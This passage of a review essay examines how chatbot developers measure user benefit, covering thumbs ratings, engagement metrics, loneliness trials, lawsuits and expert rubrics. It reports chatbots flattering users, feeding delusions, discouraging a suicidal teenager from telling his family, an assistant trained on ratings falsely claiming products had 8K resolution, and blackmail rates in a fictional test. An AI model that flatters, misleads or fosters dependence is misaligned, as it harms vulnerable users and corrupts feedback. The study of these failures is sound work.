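Nie and colleagues list two further problems that arise when a reward model learns from such ratings. The balance of positive and negative ratings varied widely between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the reward model could do well by recognising the type of conversation without assessing the answer. It also gave too much weight to the mood of the user's earlier messages and too little to the latest reply. For someone in despair, such a model might give low scores to good and bad replies alike, and a chatbot trained on those scores would learn little about how to help them.

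People who know that something has gone badly wrong may not use the thumbs. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, interviewed 13 eBay users as they tried a prototype feedback tool. Each participant imagined a problem with one of the site's AI features, such as an inaccurate or offensive answer, and showed how they would report it. They readily chose the thumbs for unhelpful answers. When they considered the problem serious or potentially harmful, some first looked for a reporting menu or customer support instead, especially if they thought the thumbs only recorded a vote. Others wanted to tell the chatbot itself.

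Existing products don't make it easy to report serious problems. Frik and colleagues inspected 40 products with AI features and found that 32 collected feedback. Most of these collected it on single answers, and few on the whole conversation, where a slowly growing delusion would be visible. When a form listed possible complaints, the list always included quality problems, such as inaccuracy, but only sometimes harm or bias.

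A study of thirteen people with imagined problems on a shopping site can't show how common this is, and a chatbot user in a crisis may behave differently. The researchers had also told participants that something was wrong, which many real users would have to notice for themselves. Real users who recognise a serious harm may complain elsewhere, and those who don't recognise it have no reason to complain, so the developer might not receive a thumbs-down from either group.

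### Cases of delusion and suicide

One of the first warnings at OpenAI came from users who were praising ChatGPT. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails in March 2025 from people who described wonderful conversations with the chatbot. They wrote that it understood them as no person ever had and was shedding light on the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked several colleagues to look into it, but the company still released the more flattering update a month later.

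Hill, Valentino-DeVries and their colleagues found nearly 50 people who had gone through a mental health crisis while talking with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. ChatGPT told one person in the group, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, that he had invented a mathematical formula that would break the internet, and advised him to warn national security agencies. The reporters also describe users who came back every day for many hours.

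Adam Raine, a teenager in California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2024 and began to talk with it about suicide in March 2025. It sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family about his plans and gave him practical instructions in its last messages. He died that April. His parents sued OpenAI for wrongful death in August 2025, and by November the company faced five such suits. After the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

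Similar suits have continued. Harrison Dupré's *You Are Not Delusional... You Are Prophetic* (2026) reports one alleging that ChatGPT stoked the religious delusions of an Alabama woman who took her own life in 2025. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers another, brought by a mother who blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death. The daughter was still confiding in ChatGPT on her last night, which suggests that she trusted it to the end. According to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), eight state attorneys general and five private plaintiffs brought new suits against OpenAI in a single week of October 2026. Tech Justice Law, which represents plaintiffs, filed three complaints that week, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

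A complaint gives one side's account, and the plaintiffs choose which messages to quote. In a case from the same month, the parents of Bowen Wan allege that ChatGPT helped her taper her daily dose of an epilepsy drug from 400 milligrams to nothing before she died. No court has yet tested the claim that this contributed to her death (EconoTimes, *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug*).

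None of these reports includes a thumbs rating. The evidence that people valued the chatbot is that they kept returning to it and confiding in it, which is a reasonable sign of trust but could also mean they had nobody else. Even so, a few well-documented cases are enough to show that people in serious danger do not always notice that a chatbot isn't helping and stop using it. The cases also show details that averages hide, such as a chatbot recommending a crisis line and later undermining that advice in the same series of conversations.

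The cases can't show how often this happens, since reporters and lawyers look for the worst outcomes among hundreds of millions of users. It is also hard to tell from a single case what the chatbot caused. Someone who is becoming manic may talk to a chatbot more because of the mania, and might have reached the same crisis without the chatbot. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Among that many people, some would suffer terrible crises whatever the chatbot said.

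The cases also don't show that vulnerable people judge answers worse than others would. Showing this would require knowing how someone without the illness or loneliness would have responded to the same messages, and court records don't include people who received similar flattery and dismissed it.

Some of the people harmed did come to see the chatbot's advice as harmful, but only after a medical emergency. The Florida pastor who sued over a blood clot in his lungs alleges that ChatGPT often mixed its medical advice with spiritual guidance (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) describes a suit by a man with bipolar disorder, who says the chatbot encouraged his manic thinking before he attempted suicide. In the cases of Adam Raine and Bowen Wan, their parents made the complaint.

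## Engagement as a measure of benefit

Some people who went through a crisis while using ChatGPT returned to it for hours every day. An engagement metric counts each of those days in the chatbot's favour because it records only that they came back.

The case for engagement metrics is that people tend to drop things that don't help them. Return visits also avoid some faults of thumbs ratings. They provide data on every user, whereas very few users press a button, and a user who learns after a week that the advice was bad can still stop using the product. Even companionship, the use that worries critics most, can do people some good, as De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. A review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), describes the relief from loneliness as temporary, but greater than people got from watching YouTube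 or writing a journal, and comparable to the relief from talking to a human stranger.

But people also return to things out of dependence, from a habit they no longer enjoy, or because their problem is still unsolved. Someone with a rash may not use a chatbot again that week if it sends them to a doctor, but will return if it suggests a series of useless creams. Meta's prediction of whether a user will reply within ten minutes has the same weakness, since someone who has just received a complete answer may have nothing to add.

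### A model in which use rises and benefit falls

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare online platforms to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host may refill it, although the guest hoped someone would take it away. They model each user as having a thoughtful self and an impulsive self, and judge benefit by what the thoughtful self wants.

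The user looks through a series of items, such as posts or videos. Each item is worth $v$ on average to the thoughtful self until it has had enough, and costs $W$, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item, the thoughtful self wants to continue with probability $q$. The impulsive self wants the next item with probability $p$, and when it does, the user carries on regardless of what the thoughtful self wants. The expected length of a session, $T$, and its expected net benefit, $S$, are

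$$E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad E[S] = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The first term in each formula covers the part of the session that the thoughtful self wanted. The second covers the rest, when the user is only losing time. If the net benefit would be negative, the user stays away. The table uses $v = 2$ and $W = 1$.

| Product | $q$ | $p$ | Items per session | Net benefit |
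|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds the user's interest for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Somewhat compulsive | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Very compulsive | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| As compulsive as the user will accept | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| More compulsive still | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

A company that sees sessions grow from five items to ten can't tell whether it has doubled the benefit to users or eliminated it. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the company can change only how compulsive its content is, the level that maximizes engagement always leaves the user with no net benefit. If the content is any more compulsive than that, the user suddenly quits. The researchers assume the company wants its users to be happy, so the problem doesn't depend on greed. More compulsive content is sometimes also more enjoyable, in which case engagement and benefit can rise together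 at first and then diverge.

In this model, the thoughtful self decides whether to visit, and it foresees how long the impulsive self will stay. A visit is therefore some evidence that the user expects to benefit, and much stronger evidence than a long session. That is a reason to prefer return visits to time spent. This inference only works if people know their own habits. Someone who opens an app without thinking, or who overestimates how much it helps, can keep returning to something that leaves them worse off than staying away. The model also treats each item as independent of the last, which suits a feed of videos better than a long conversation that may change what the user believes.

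Social media provides some evidence of the same gap. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who stopped using it were no less happy, and some were happier. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), an experiment on Twitter, compared the site's engagement-based ranking with a list of the newest posts. The ranking showed people more political content that was angry and hostile, and users did not prefer the political posts it picked.

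### Breadth and depth at Meta

Meta's two metrics, breadth and depth, can move in opposite directions. Suppose four people have access to a chatbot for a week. One uses it on all seven days and sends 60 messages, one uses it on four days and sends 20, one uses it on three days and sends 10, and the last never opens it. Breadth is the average share of days on which the four people used it, or 50%. Depth is the average number of messages among the three who used it, or 30. If the person who sent 10 messages stops using it and the others continue as before, the next week's depth rises to 40 even though total use has fallen. Breadth drops to 39%, so a developer needs to look at both metrics.

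Nie and colleagues report each new version's results as a percentage change from the model it was tested against. They also report how often a reward model scored the new version's replies higher than the old version's, in both real users' conversations and internal ones.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Reward model prefers it, users' conversations | Reward model prefers it, internal conversations |
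|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | -2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Version 12 scored highest of any version on users' conversations, but breadth stayed flat and depth fell. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the chatbot towards replies that the reward model could not judge reliably. They now treat a large gap between the two scores as a warning and aim to keep the preference rate below 65%, ideally around 60%. The limit is only a rough guide, since version 14 exceeded it on users' conversations and had the largest gain in breadth.

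Meta discovered the failure by comparing the reward model's score with actual engagement. The score is a stand-in for engagement, which is itself a stand-in for benefit. If engagement did not reflect benefit, the tests would not have shown it. Nie and colleagues tracked refusals, tone, formatting and many other features of the replies, but they report no measure of users' well-being, even though they describe well-being as one of the product's purposes.

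The 18.2% gain for version 11 is the increase in active users' use of the chatbot during one week. A week is too short to show whether the extra use lasted, whether it replaced time with friends, or whether some users later quit in disgust. The test could also miss a benefit, since a lonely user whom the chatbot persuaded to join a choir might use it a little less on rehearsal nights.

### Wanting a chatbot more while liking it less

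Psychologists distinguish between liking something (the pleasure it gives) and wanting it (the urge to seek it out). The two usually go together, but in addiction people can want something more and more while enjoying it less. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots can cause a mild form of this split. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B and had them talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions cold and formal and others warm and eager to form a relationship.

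| Outcome | Warm versions compared with cold ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was (0 to 100) | +7.4 |
| How helpful it was (0 to 100) | +0.2, not significant |
| Sadness when conversations ended (0 to 100) | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future (0 to 100) | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after four weeks | No difference |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 standard deviations, not significant |

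The warm versions were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first conversation but only 4 points more engaging in the twentieth, because people found the warm versions less engaging over time and the cold ones more engaging. The fitted trends suggest that only about a fifth of this narrowing would have appeared in the first five sessions, so a one-week test would have overstated how much people liked the warm versions in the long run. Over the month, participants became sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness grew faster with the warm versions. Most of the increase came in the last week, though, when participants were about to lose access.

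Participants' ratings of how helpful the chatbot was matched the health results much better than their ratings of how engaging it was. Neither rated helpfulness nor health differed between the warm and cold versions. People may therefore be able to tell a useful chatbot from a pleasant one if developers ask how helpful it was rather than how engaging.

Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting had risen or fallen, and 23% wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. That figure is not informative by itself, because random variation would put about a quarter of people in each of the four groups. But participants were randomly assigned to versions of the chatbot, and for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed this pattern. When the conversations were also about emotional topics, it was about one more for every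 11.

The effects were strongest for moderately warm versions and weaker for the warmest, which seemed to put people off. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was a little over half as warm as the version that produced the most attachment. Because participants had to talk to the chatbot on schedule, the trial mainly measured what they felt and intended, not how much they would have chosen to use it.

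### Heavy users and reverse causation

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025), a joint study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, used automated classifiers to search more than three million real conversations for emotional signs, such as a user seeking support or expressing affection. Among about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most showed these signs rarely or never. The signs were common in the top tenth, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations.

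This concentration matters because depth gives more weight to people who use a product more. Suppose 90 users send 10 messages a week and 10 users send 200. Those 10 users send 69% of all the messages. If a new version makes them send 20% more, depth rises by 14%, but the same increase among the other 90 would raise it by only 6%. A dependent user who rates once is counted once in a tally of thumbs ratings, but can count as much as 20 other users in a measure of depth.

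The same project included a trial in which 981 people were asked to use GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, with individual averages ranging from 1 to almost 28. After adjusting for initial levels of each measure, people who used it longer were lonelier at the end, socialised less, and showed more emotional dependence and compulsive use.

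The researchers randomised whether the chatbot communicated by text or voice, how expressive the voice was, and what people talked about. Another version of the paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), reports no significant effects of those conditions. The researchers did not assign how long people used the chatbot, so the link with heavy use could run the other way. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week may become lonelier and talk to the chatbot more as a result, and adjusting for loneliness at the start doesn't correct for that. The trial also had no comparison group without a chatbot. Participants became slightly less lonely on average, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season might explain this. Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited completed the study.

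A longer study has similar problems. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, and reached 439 again about a year later. People who used it most intensively at the start tended to remain heavy users, and those who were still heavy users had slightly lower well-being than their earlier answers predicted. They also spent less time with other people in person, which accounted for much of the link. But only the second survey asked about time with other people, so the researchers can't tell whether chatbots replaced friends or people with fewer friends turned to chatbots. Heavy users were also less likely to answer the second survey, so the study may have missed some of the people who did worst or best.

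*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) is the most direct attempt to separate the two directions without an experiment. It surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries four times over a year. People who felt more emotionally isolated went on to use chatbots more for company, and people who used them more for company went on to feel more isolated, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* (2026). On a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted more use, but not the reverse.

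If lonely people use chatbots more, a rise in engagement may partly reflect a rise in loneliness. Engagement would then be a poor measure of benefit, even if chatbots did lonely people no harm.

### Trials that assign the use

Randomly assigning chatbot use removes the problem of reverse causation. In the largest such trial, reported in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (2026), Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked half of a large sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The others carried on as usual. The conversations made people lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed in mood. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, a Fortune article by Osmonbekov (2026), puts the sample at 12,365 and adds that people in the chatbot group ate alone more often and saw less of friends and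 family. Yet they rated their AI conversations as more pleasant, on average, than the control group did.

The trial is the best evidence so far that approval and use can both rise while well-being falls. But participants talked to a chatbot because researchers had asked them to, and people who choose to may benefit more. According to the AEA RCT Registry's *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*, the researchers also surveyed participants only twice, four weeks apart, so they can't say whether the effects lasted. Fréget suggested to Fortune that some conversations may prolong brooding and make people less inclined to go out. Kirk's trial gives this some support, since participants who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics.

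Smaller trials have mostly found little effect in either direction. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 183 people spent ten minutes a day for 21 days either talking to a companion chatbot or playing word games, and the chatbot had no significant overall effect on their social health. In a two-week trial with 296 first-year students, described in UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), a supportive chatbot reduced loneliness no more than writing one sentence a day in a journal, while texting with a randomly chosen fellow student did reduce it. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* notes that the paired students had met briefly beforehand, which may have given them an advantage. The same review describes a more favourable six-week study, in which college students with a wellness chatbot improved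 more than students without one.

The type of use may help explain why these results differ. A few minutes with a chatbot can relieve loneliness for a while, and a chatbot designed to support well-being may do lasting good. A month of daily personal conversations with a general-purpose chatbot seems, on average, to have no benefit or to do a little harm. An engagement metric would count all three as successes.

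None of these trials shows whether the loneliest people fare better or worse than others. Dunn, who worked on both the year-long survey and the student trial, calls this an urgent open question. She also compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if you are starving and there is nothing else. By that reasoning, a very isolated person might gain more from a chatbot than someone who gives up an evening with friends for it. In Kleinberg's model, the isolated person has a low $W$ because they have few better uses for the time. Engagement can't be used to tell these two users apart, since both come back every night.

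### What companies say they aim for

Companies differ more in their statements than in their metrics. Nie and colleagues state that their goal at Meta was to increase the breadth and depth of engagement. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has argued that most people want more social connection than they have and that chatbots could help, Osmonbekov reports. The French trial is evidence against that claim for personal conversations with current chatbots, though it did not test Meta's characters.

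OpenAI says it doesn't judge success by time spent but does track whether people return. In Meta's terms, time spent is a form of depth and return visits are a form of breadth. Kleinberg's model offers some support for OpenAI's choice, as long as people return deliberately. But tracking daily return visits did not alert OpenAI to the flattery in the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

Phang and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI, conclude from their data that developers need to look at specific groups of users as well as averages for the whole platform. The same applies to return visits. If a new version brings back many satisfied users and a few who can't stop, the daily return rate counts both groups the same way.

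## Other signals, and who should judge

Return visits and thumbs ratings both rely on users who may not know whether a chatbot helped them. Developers can instead show raters the consequences of an answer before asking for a rating, have experts write the marking scheme, or contact users weeks later. The table lists these options against the four reasons people misjudge answers.

| Signal | The model hid an error | The person lacks knowledge | The effects come later | The answer changed the person's judgement |
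|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings after simulated outcomes | Helps if the outcome exposes the error | Helps if the simulation is accurate | Helps | Doesn't help if the same person rates |
| Expert rubrics | Help only if experts see the model's work | Help | Help if experts can predict the effects | Help |
| Follow-up weeks later | Helps if the user has since found the error | Helps if the user has since learned more | Helps | Helps only if it asks about events, not opinions |

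Developers can also report results separately for vulnerable users or train models on written principles. Neither method assesses an answer by itself, so both need another signal.

### Ratings after simulated outcomes

A rating given at the end of a conversation includes a guess about how things will turn out, and a chatbot can raise its rating by making that guess too optimistic. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried to remove this incentive by simulating the outcome and asking for the rating afterwards. Let $s$ stand for the facts that decide how a choice turns out, such as whether a television has the resolution the customer needs, and let $U(s)$ be the benefit of the choice. An immediate rating depends on $b$, the user's beliefs after the conversation. A hindsight rating depends instead on $P$, a simulation that takes no account of what the chatbot told the user:

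$$V_{\text{immediate}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}[U(s)] \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}[U(s)]$$

A chatbot can increase the first quantity by misleading the user, but it can increase the second only by helping the user make a better choice.

Liang and colleagues trained small Llama models as shopping assistants. Only the assistant could see the products' details. A larger model played the customer, decided what to buy and picked the better of two conversations. It picked before learning whether the product was suitable for one version of the assistant, and afterwards for the other. Training on the choices made beforehand left simulated customers more satisfied but with worse purchases. In one example, the assistant claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did.

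The researchers then had 200 people shop with one assistant or the other. Each person had a requirement that their purchase had to meet, and rated the service before and after learning whether it did.

| Measure | Trained on immediate choices | Trained on choices in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (-1 to 1) | -0.16 | 0.43 |
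| Regret rate, based on returned products | 64% | 23% |

Buying nothing counted as a benefit of 0 and buying an unsuitable product as -1. A suitable product scored between 0 and 1, with the cheapest one scoring 1.

A developer who looked only at immediate ratings would have seen no real difference between the two assistants. These ratings correlated with actual benefit among people who used the assistant trained in hindsight, but not significantly among people who used the other. Ordinary ratings may therefore be fairly informative about an honest model but lose their value once training has taught the model to oversell.

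Shopping is an easy case, because a simulator can look up whether a television has 8K resolution. A medical simulator would have to correctly predict what happens to untreated patients. If it shared the chatbot's error that treatment for diabetic ketoacidosis can wait two days, it would simulate a recovery and the rater would approve of the advice. Liang and colleagues point out that the chatbot has no incentive to exploit such errors by misleading the user, but the errors would still enter the training data.

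Rare harms are a problem even for an accurate simulator. Suppose that each patient who sees a doctor loses 1 unit of benefit in time and worry, but one in 20 is saved from a loss of 100. The advice to go is clearly right, since it prevents an average loss of 5 and causes a loss of only 1. But if each rater sees a single simulated outcome, 19 out of 20 will see a wasted trip and prefer the answer that told the patient to stay at home. To avoid this, raters would need to see the full range of outcomes, or say how good or bad each outcome was.

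People rating in hindsight can also miss harm from things they decided not to do. In the human study, only buyers learned anything new before the second rating. If the assistant had wrongly told someone that no product was suitable, that person would have bought nothing and had no reason to lower the score.

If a chatbot has changed someone's judgement, they may also misjudge the outcome. Someone convinced that their family is spying on them could see a simulated break with the family as a good result. An outside rater would be less likely to make that mistake, but would have to judge what is good for a stranger.

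### Expert rubrics and clinical review

A rubric is a list of criteria for marking an answer, such as whether it tells a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance. OpenAI built HealthBench, released in 2025, with 262 physicians. It contains 5,000 realistic health conversations and 48,562 criteria, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. An AI judge checks whether an answer meets each criterion, so a developer can apply the physicians' knowledge to far more answers than the physicians could read.

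Physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 such judgments, most of them made by pairs of physicians, and found disagreement in 22.5% of cases. This level of agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two people marking at random at that rate would disagree in only about 35% of cases.

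Experts' disagreement was above average on emergency referrals (25.8%), where mistakes can do the most harm, and higher still on whether the chatbot should have asked for more context (30%). Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. This suggests that experts would agree more if they knew more about the user, though perhaps only slightly, because these gaps explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

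A successor, HealthBench Professional, covers consultations, documentation and medical research, according to *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership). By June 2026 physicians had reviewed more than 700,000 example answers for OpenAI. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) also describes a comparison with answers that physicians wrote with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians rated answers from GPT-5.5 Instant, the free model, higher than the physicians' answers on every criterion, including accuracy and helpfulness for health decisions.

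This is much better evidence of medical quality than a thumbs rating, but the panel judged text and didn't observe patients. In Bean's trial, chatbots often named the right condition, but participants still failed to choose it. A chatbot can therefore score very well on a rubric but help users less than the score implies.

OpenAI has used clinicians in a similar way for conversations about distress. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that more than 170 clinicians helped to write ideal answers, rate responses or advise on the approach. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared over 1,800 responses to difficult conversations. They found that an updated GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o for psychosis and mania, 42% fewer for emotional reliance on the chatbot, and 52% fewer for suicide and self-harm. OpenAI doesn't give the original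 rates, so a 39% reduction could mean a fall from 50% to about 30%, or from 10% to about 6%. The experts agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time.

Two studies found very different levels of agreement among mental health experts. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists scored 360 AI answers on eight qualities, such as empathy and the severity of potential harm. Real differences between the answers accounted for 9% to 30% of the variation in scores, depending on the quality. The psychiatrists disagreed most on answers about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, and least on answers about ADHD.

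Some of this disagreement was about principles. One psychiatrist scored 92% of the answers 2 out of 5 for setting boundaries because they didn't remind the user that they came from an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. An average of their scores would represent neither view. Despite the low figures, the psychiatrists' scores typically differed from the average by only about half a point. If most answers are of similar quality, even small differences between raters can be much larger than the differences between answers.

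Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, found much better agreement. Six clinicians at the mental health company Spring Health used a 30-item form to assess 90 simulated conversations, with three assessing each one. Their agreement was 0.77, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Agreement between their consensus and an AI judge using the same form was 0.81.

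The form probably explains much of the difference between the studies. It covers specific behaviour, such as whether the chatbot asked a direct question about suicidal thoughts, which is easier to agree on than how much harm an answer might do. Chatbots also lose points for failing to mention that they are AI, so raters using the form don't have to decide the question that divided Jafari's psychiatrists. A detailed rubric therefore makes judgments more consistent partly because the people who wrote it have already decided some of the disputed questions.

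Such a rubric may let non-experts apply expert standards. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), psychologists and psychiatrists helped write criteria for answers to people with symptoms of psychosis. Non-specialist raters reached substantial agreement when applying these criteria.

Rubrics mainly supply knowledge that the user lacks. Experts supply it too, and they are less likely than the user to have changed their minds because of the conversation. But an expert can't detect an error that the model has hidden from everyone, or see what the user did next. Judges who lack the user's context will also miss some of the risks to vulnerable people.

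### Asking what happened later

A developer can also wait for the real outcome and then ask the user about it. The wording of the question matters a lot, because questions about events can reveal harm that the user doesn't blame on the chatbot. The Swiss patient would probably still have praised ChatGPT's advice a month later, but if asked whether he had since been to hospital, and why, he could have reported the transient ischemic attack.

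It is harder to tell whether the chatbot's answer caused the event, since some people will end up in hospital whatever it tells them. The best solution is an A/B test that compares outcomes for users of two versions of the model. In Luettgau's trial, hobby suggestions seemed to help as much as serious advice, which is why the comparison is necessary.

These comparisons would have to be large. Suppose one health conversation in 1,000 leads to serious harm and a new model cuts that risk by a quarter. A developer would need replies from about 220,000 users of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual level of significance. If one user in ten replied, it would have to contact 2.2 million users of each version. Only a large developer could do this. OpenAI, for example, says that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health every week.

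Drop-out is a harder problem. Most of the people recruited for Fang's month-long trial never finished it, and those who drop out may be the ones who were harmed. Suppose an update doubles the rate of harm from 2% to 4%. If harmed users reply a third as often as others under both versions, the rate among replies rises from 0.7% to 1.4%, which is too low but still shows that harm has doubled. If harmed users of the new version reply only a sixth as often, perhaps because more of them are seriously ill, the rate among replies is 0.7% for both versions and the developer sees no change.

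Follow-up also reduces users' privacy. Sharma and colleagues explain that privacy restrictions limited them to single conversations, which is one reason they mostly measured the potential for harm rather than harm itself. Linking conversations to medical records would reduce the problem of drop-out, but many people would reasonably refuse. Even a message asking how someone is feeling could expose them if a partner or parent saw it. A paid panel of volunteers would avoid secret tracking, but people in crisis may be the least likely to join.

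### Results for each group of users

An average can hide serious harm to a small group. Suppose a chatbot gives safe answers 95% of the time to most users, but only 60% of the time to the one user in 300 who is severely vulnerable. If an update lowers the second figure to 40%, the overall average falls by less than a tenth of a percentage point, while reporting the groups separately shows the full 20-point drop.

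Another option is to weight each result $q$ by the user's stakes $s$, which gives the score $E[sq]/E[s]$. This gives a developer one number to optimise, but someone has to choose the weights. If one user in 300 is severely vulnerable and counts 300 times as much as anyone else, that group determines about half of the score, and a few mistakes about who belongs in it can change the result. Reporting a separate figure for each group avoids this and keeps the trade-off between them visible.

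Kempermann and colleagues recommend testing answers against user profiles at several levels of vulnerability. Invented profiles don't intrude on anyone's privacy, but they may not resemble real users. The researchers also see a possible legal reason to test this way. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online search engines to assess serious harm to physical and mental well-being, and the researchers argue that tests designed for a generic user can't satisfy such a duty.

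Vulnerable people are hard to find among real users because they are rare. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If a detector caught 95% of these users and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, only about one in eight of the people it flagged would be at risk. If the rate of safe answers to at-risk users fell by 20 percentage points, the rate for the whole flagged group would fall by only 2.5 points. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and compares it to testing for a rare disease.

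Better detection generally requires more information about the user. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a compromise called safety summaries. These are short notes about earlier signs of danger, which the system keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious safety concern. In OpenAI's tests of suicide and self-harm risks that spanned several conversations, the summaries raised GPT-5.5 Instant's rate of safe responses by 39%. Evaluators gave the summaries an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes.

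Notes that help a model protect vulnerable users could also help it exploit them, as background notes did in experiments by Williams and colleagues. Developers who keep such notes therefore have a strong reason to exclude them from any training on thumbs ratings or engagement.

### Principles that rank benefit above approval

Developers can also tell a model directly what to aim for. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) sets out the values Anthropic wants its general-access models to have. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to consider users' "long-term flourishing" as well as their immediate interests, and to avoid flattering people or encouraging them to rely on it when this isn't in their interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who wants working code may not want to learn programming, but someone who depends on Claude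 for emotional support probably needs other support too.

There is good evidence that such principles can affect behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. The rate of blackmail in a fictional test fell from 65% to 19%. In another experiment, they trained a model on conversations in which users asked for advice about ethical dilemmas. Misconduct in the tests fell to about 1% when Claude had first rewritten the example answers to fit the constitution, compared with 19% without that step.

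Those tests measured blackmail, sabotage and similar misconduct, not whether users benefited. More relevantly, Anthropic found half as much sycophancy in relationship advice from Claude Opus 4.7 as from Opus 4.6. The company had added training data for such advice, and the improvement carried over to other subjects. The comparison doesn't show how much the constitution contributed or whether the users' relationships improved.

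Principles reduce a model's incentive to exploit users' mistakes, but they don't identify which answers are mistaken. A model that consistently puts a patient's long-term health first can still wrongly advise that ketoacidosis can wait. The developer must also check whether the model follows the principles, and if that check is a reward model trained on approval, the original problem returns. Even the Anthropic reward model that Sharma and colleagues tested did little to discourage risky answers.

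### The case for believing users

All of these methods transfer some authority from users to someone else, and vulnerable people have good reason to object. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term "testimonial injustice" for cases where prejudice leads a listener to give a speaker less credibility than they deserve. *Epistemic injustice in healthcare* (2014), by Havi Carel and Ian James Kidd, applies the idea to illness, arguing that people often presume patients are confused or emotionally unstable and so discount what they report, even about their own symptoms. Phoebe Tesoriere, who had been misdiagnosed for years, would have faced a similar injustice if a system had given her thumbs-up less weight because she was ill.

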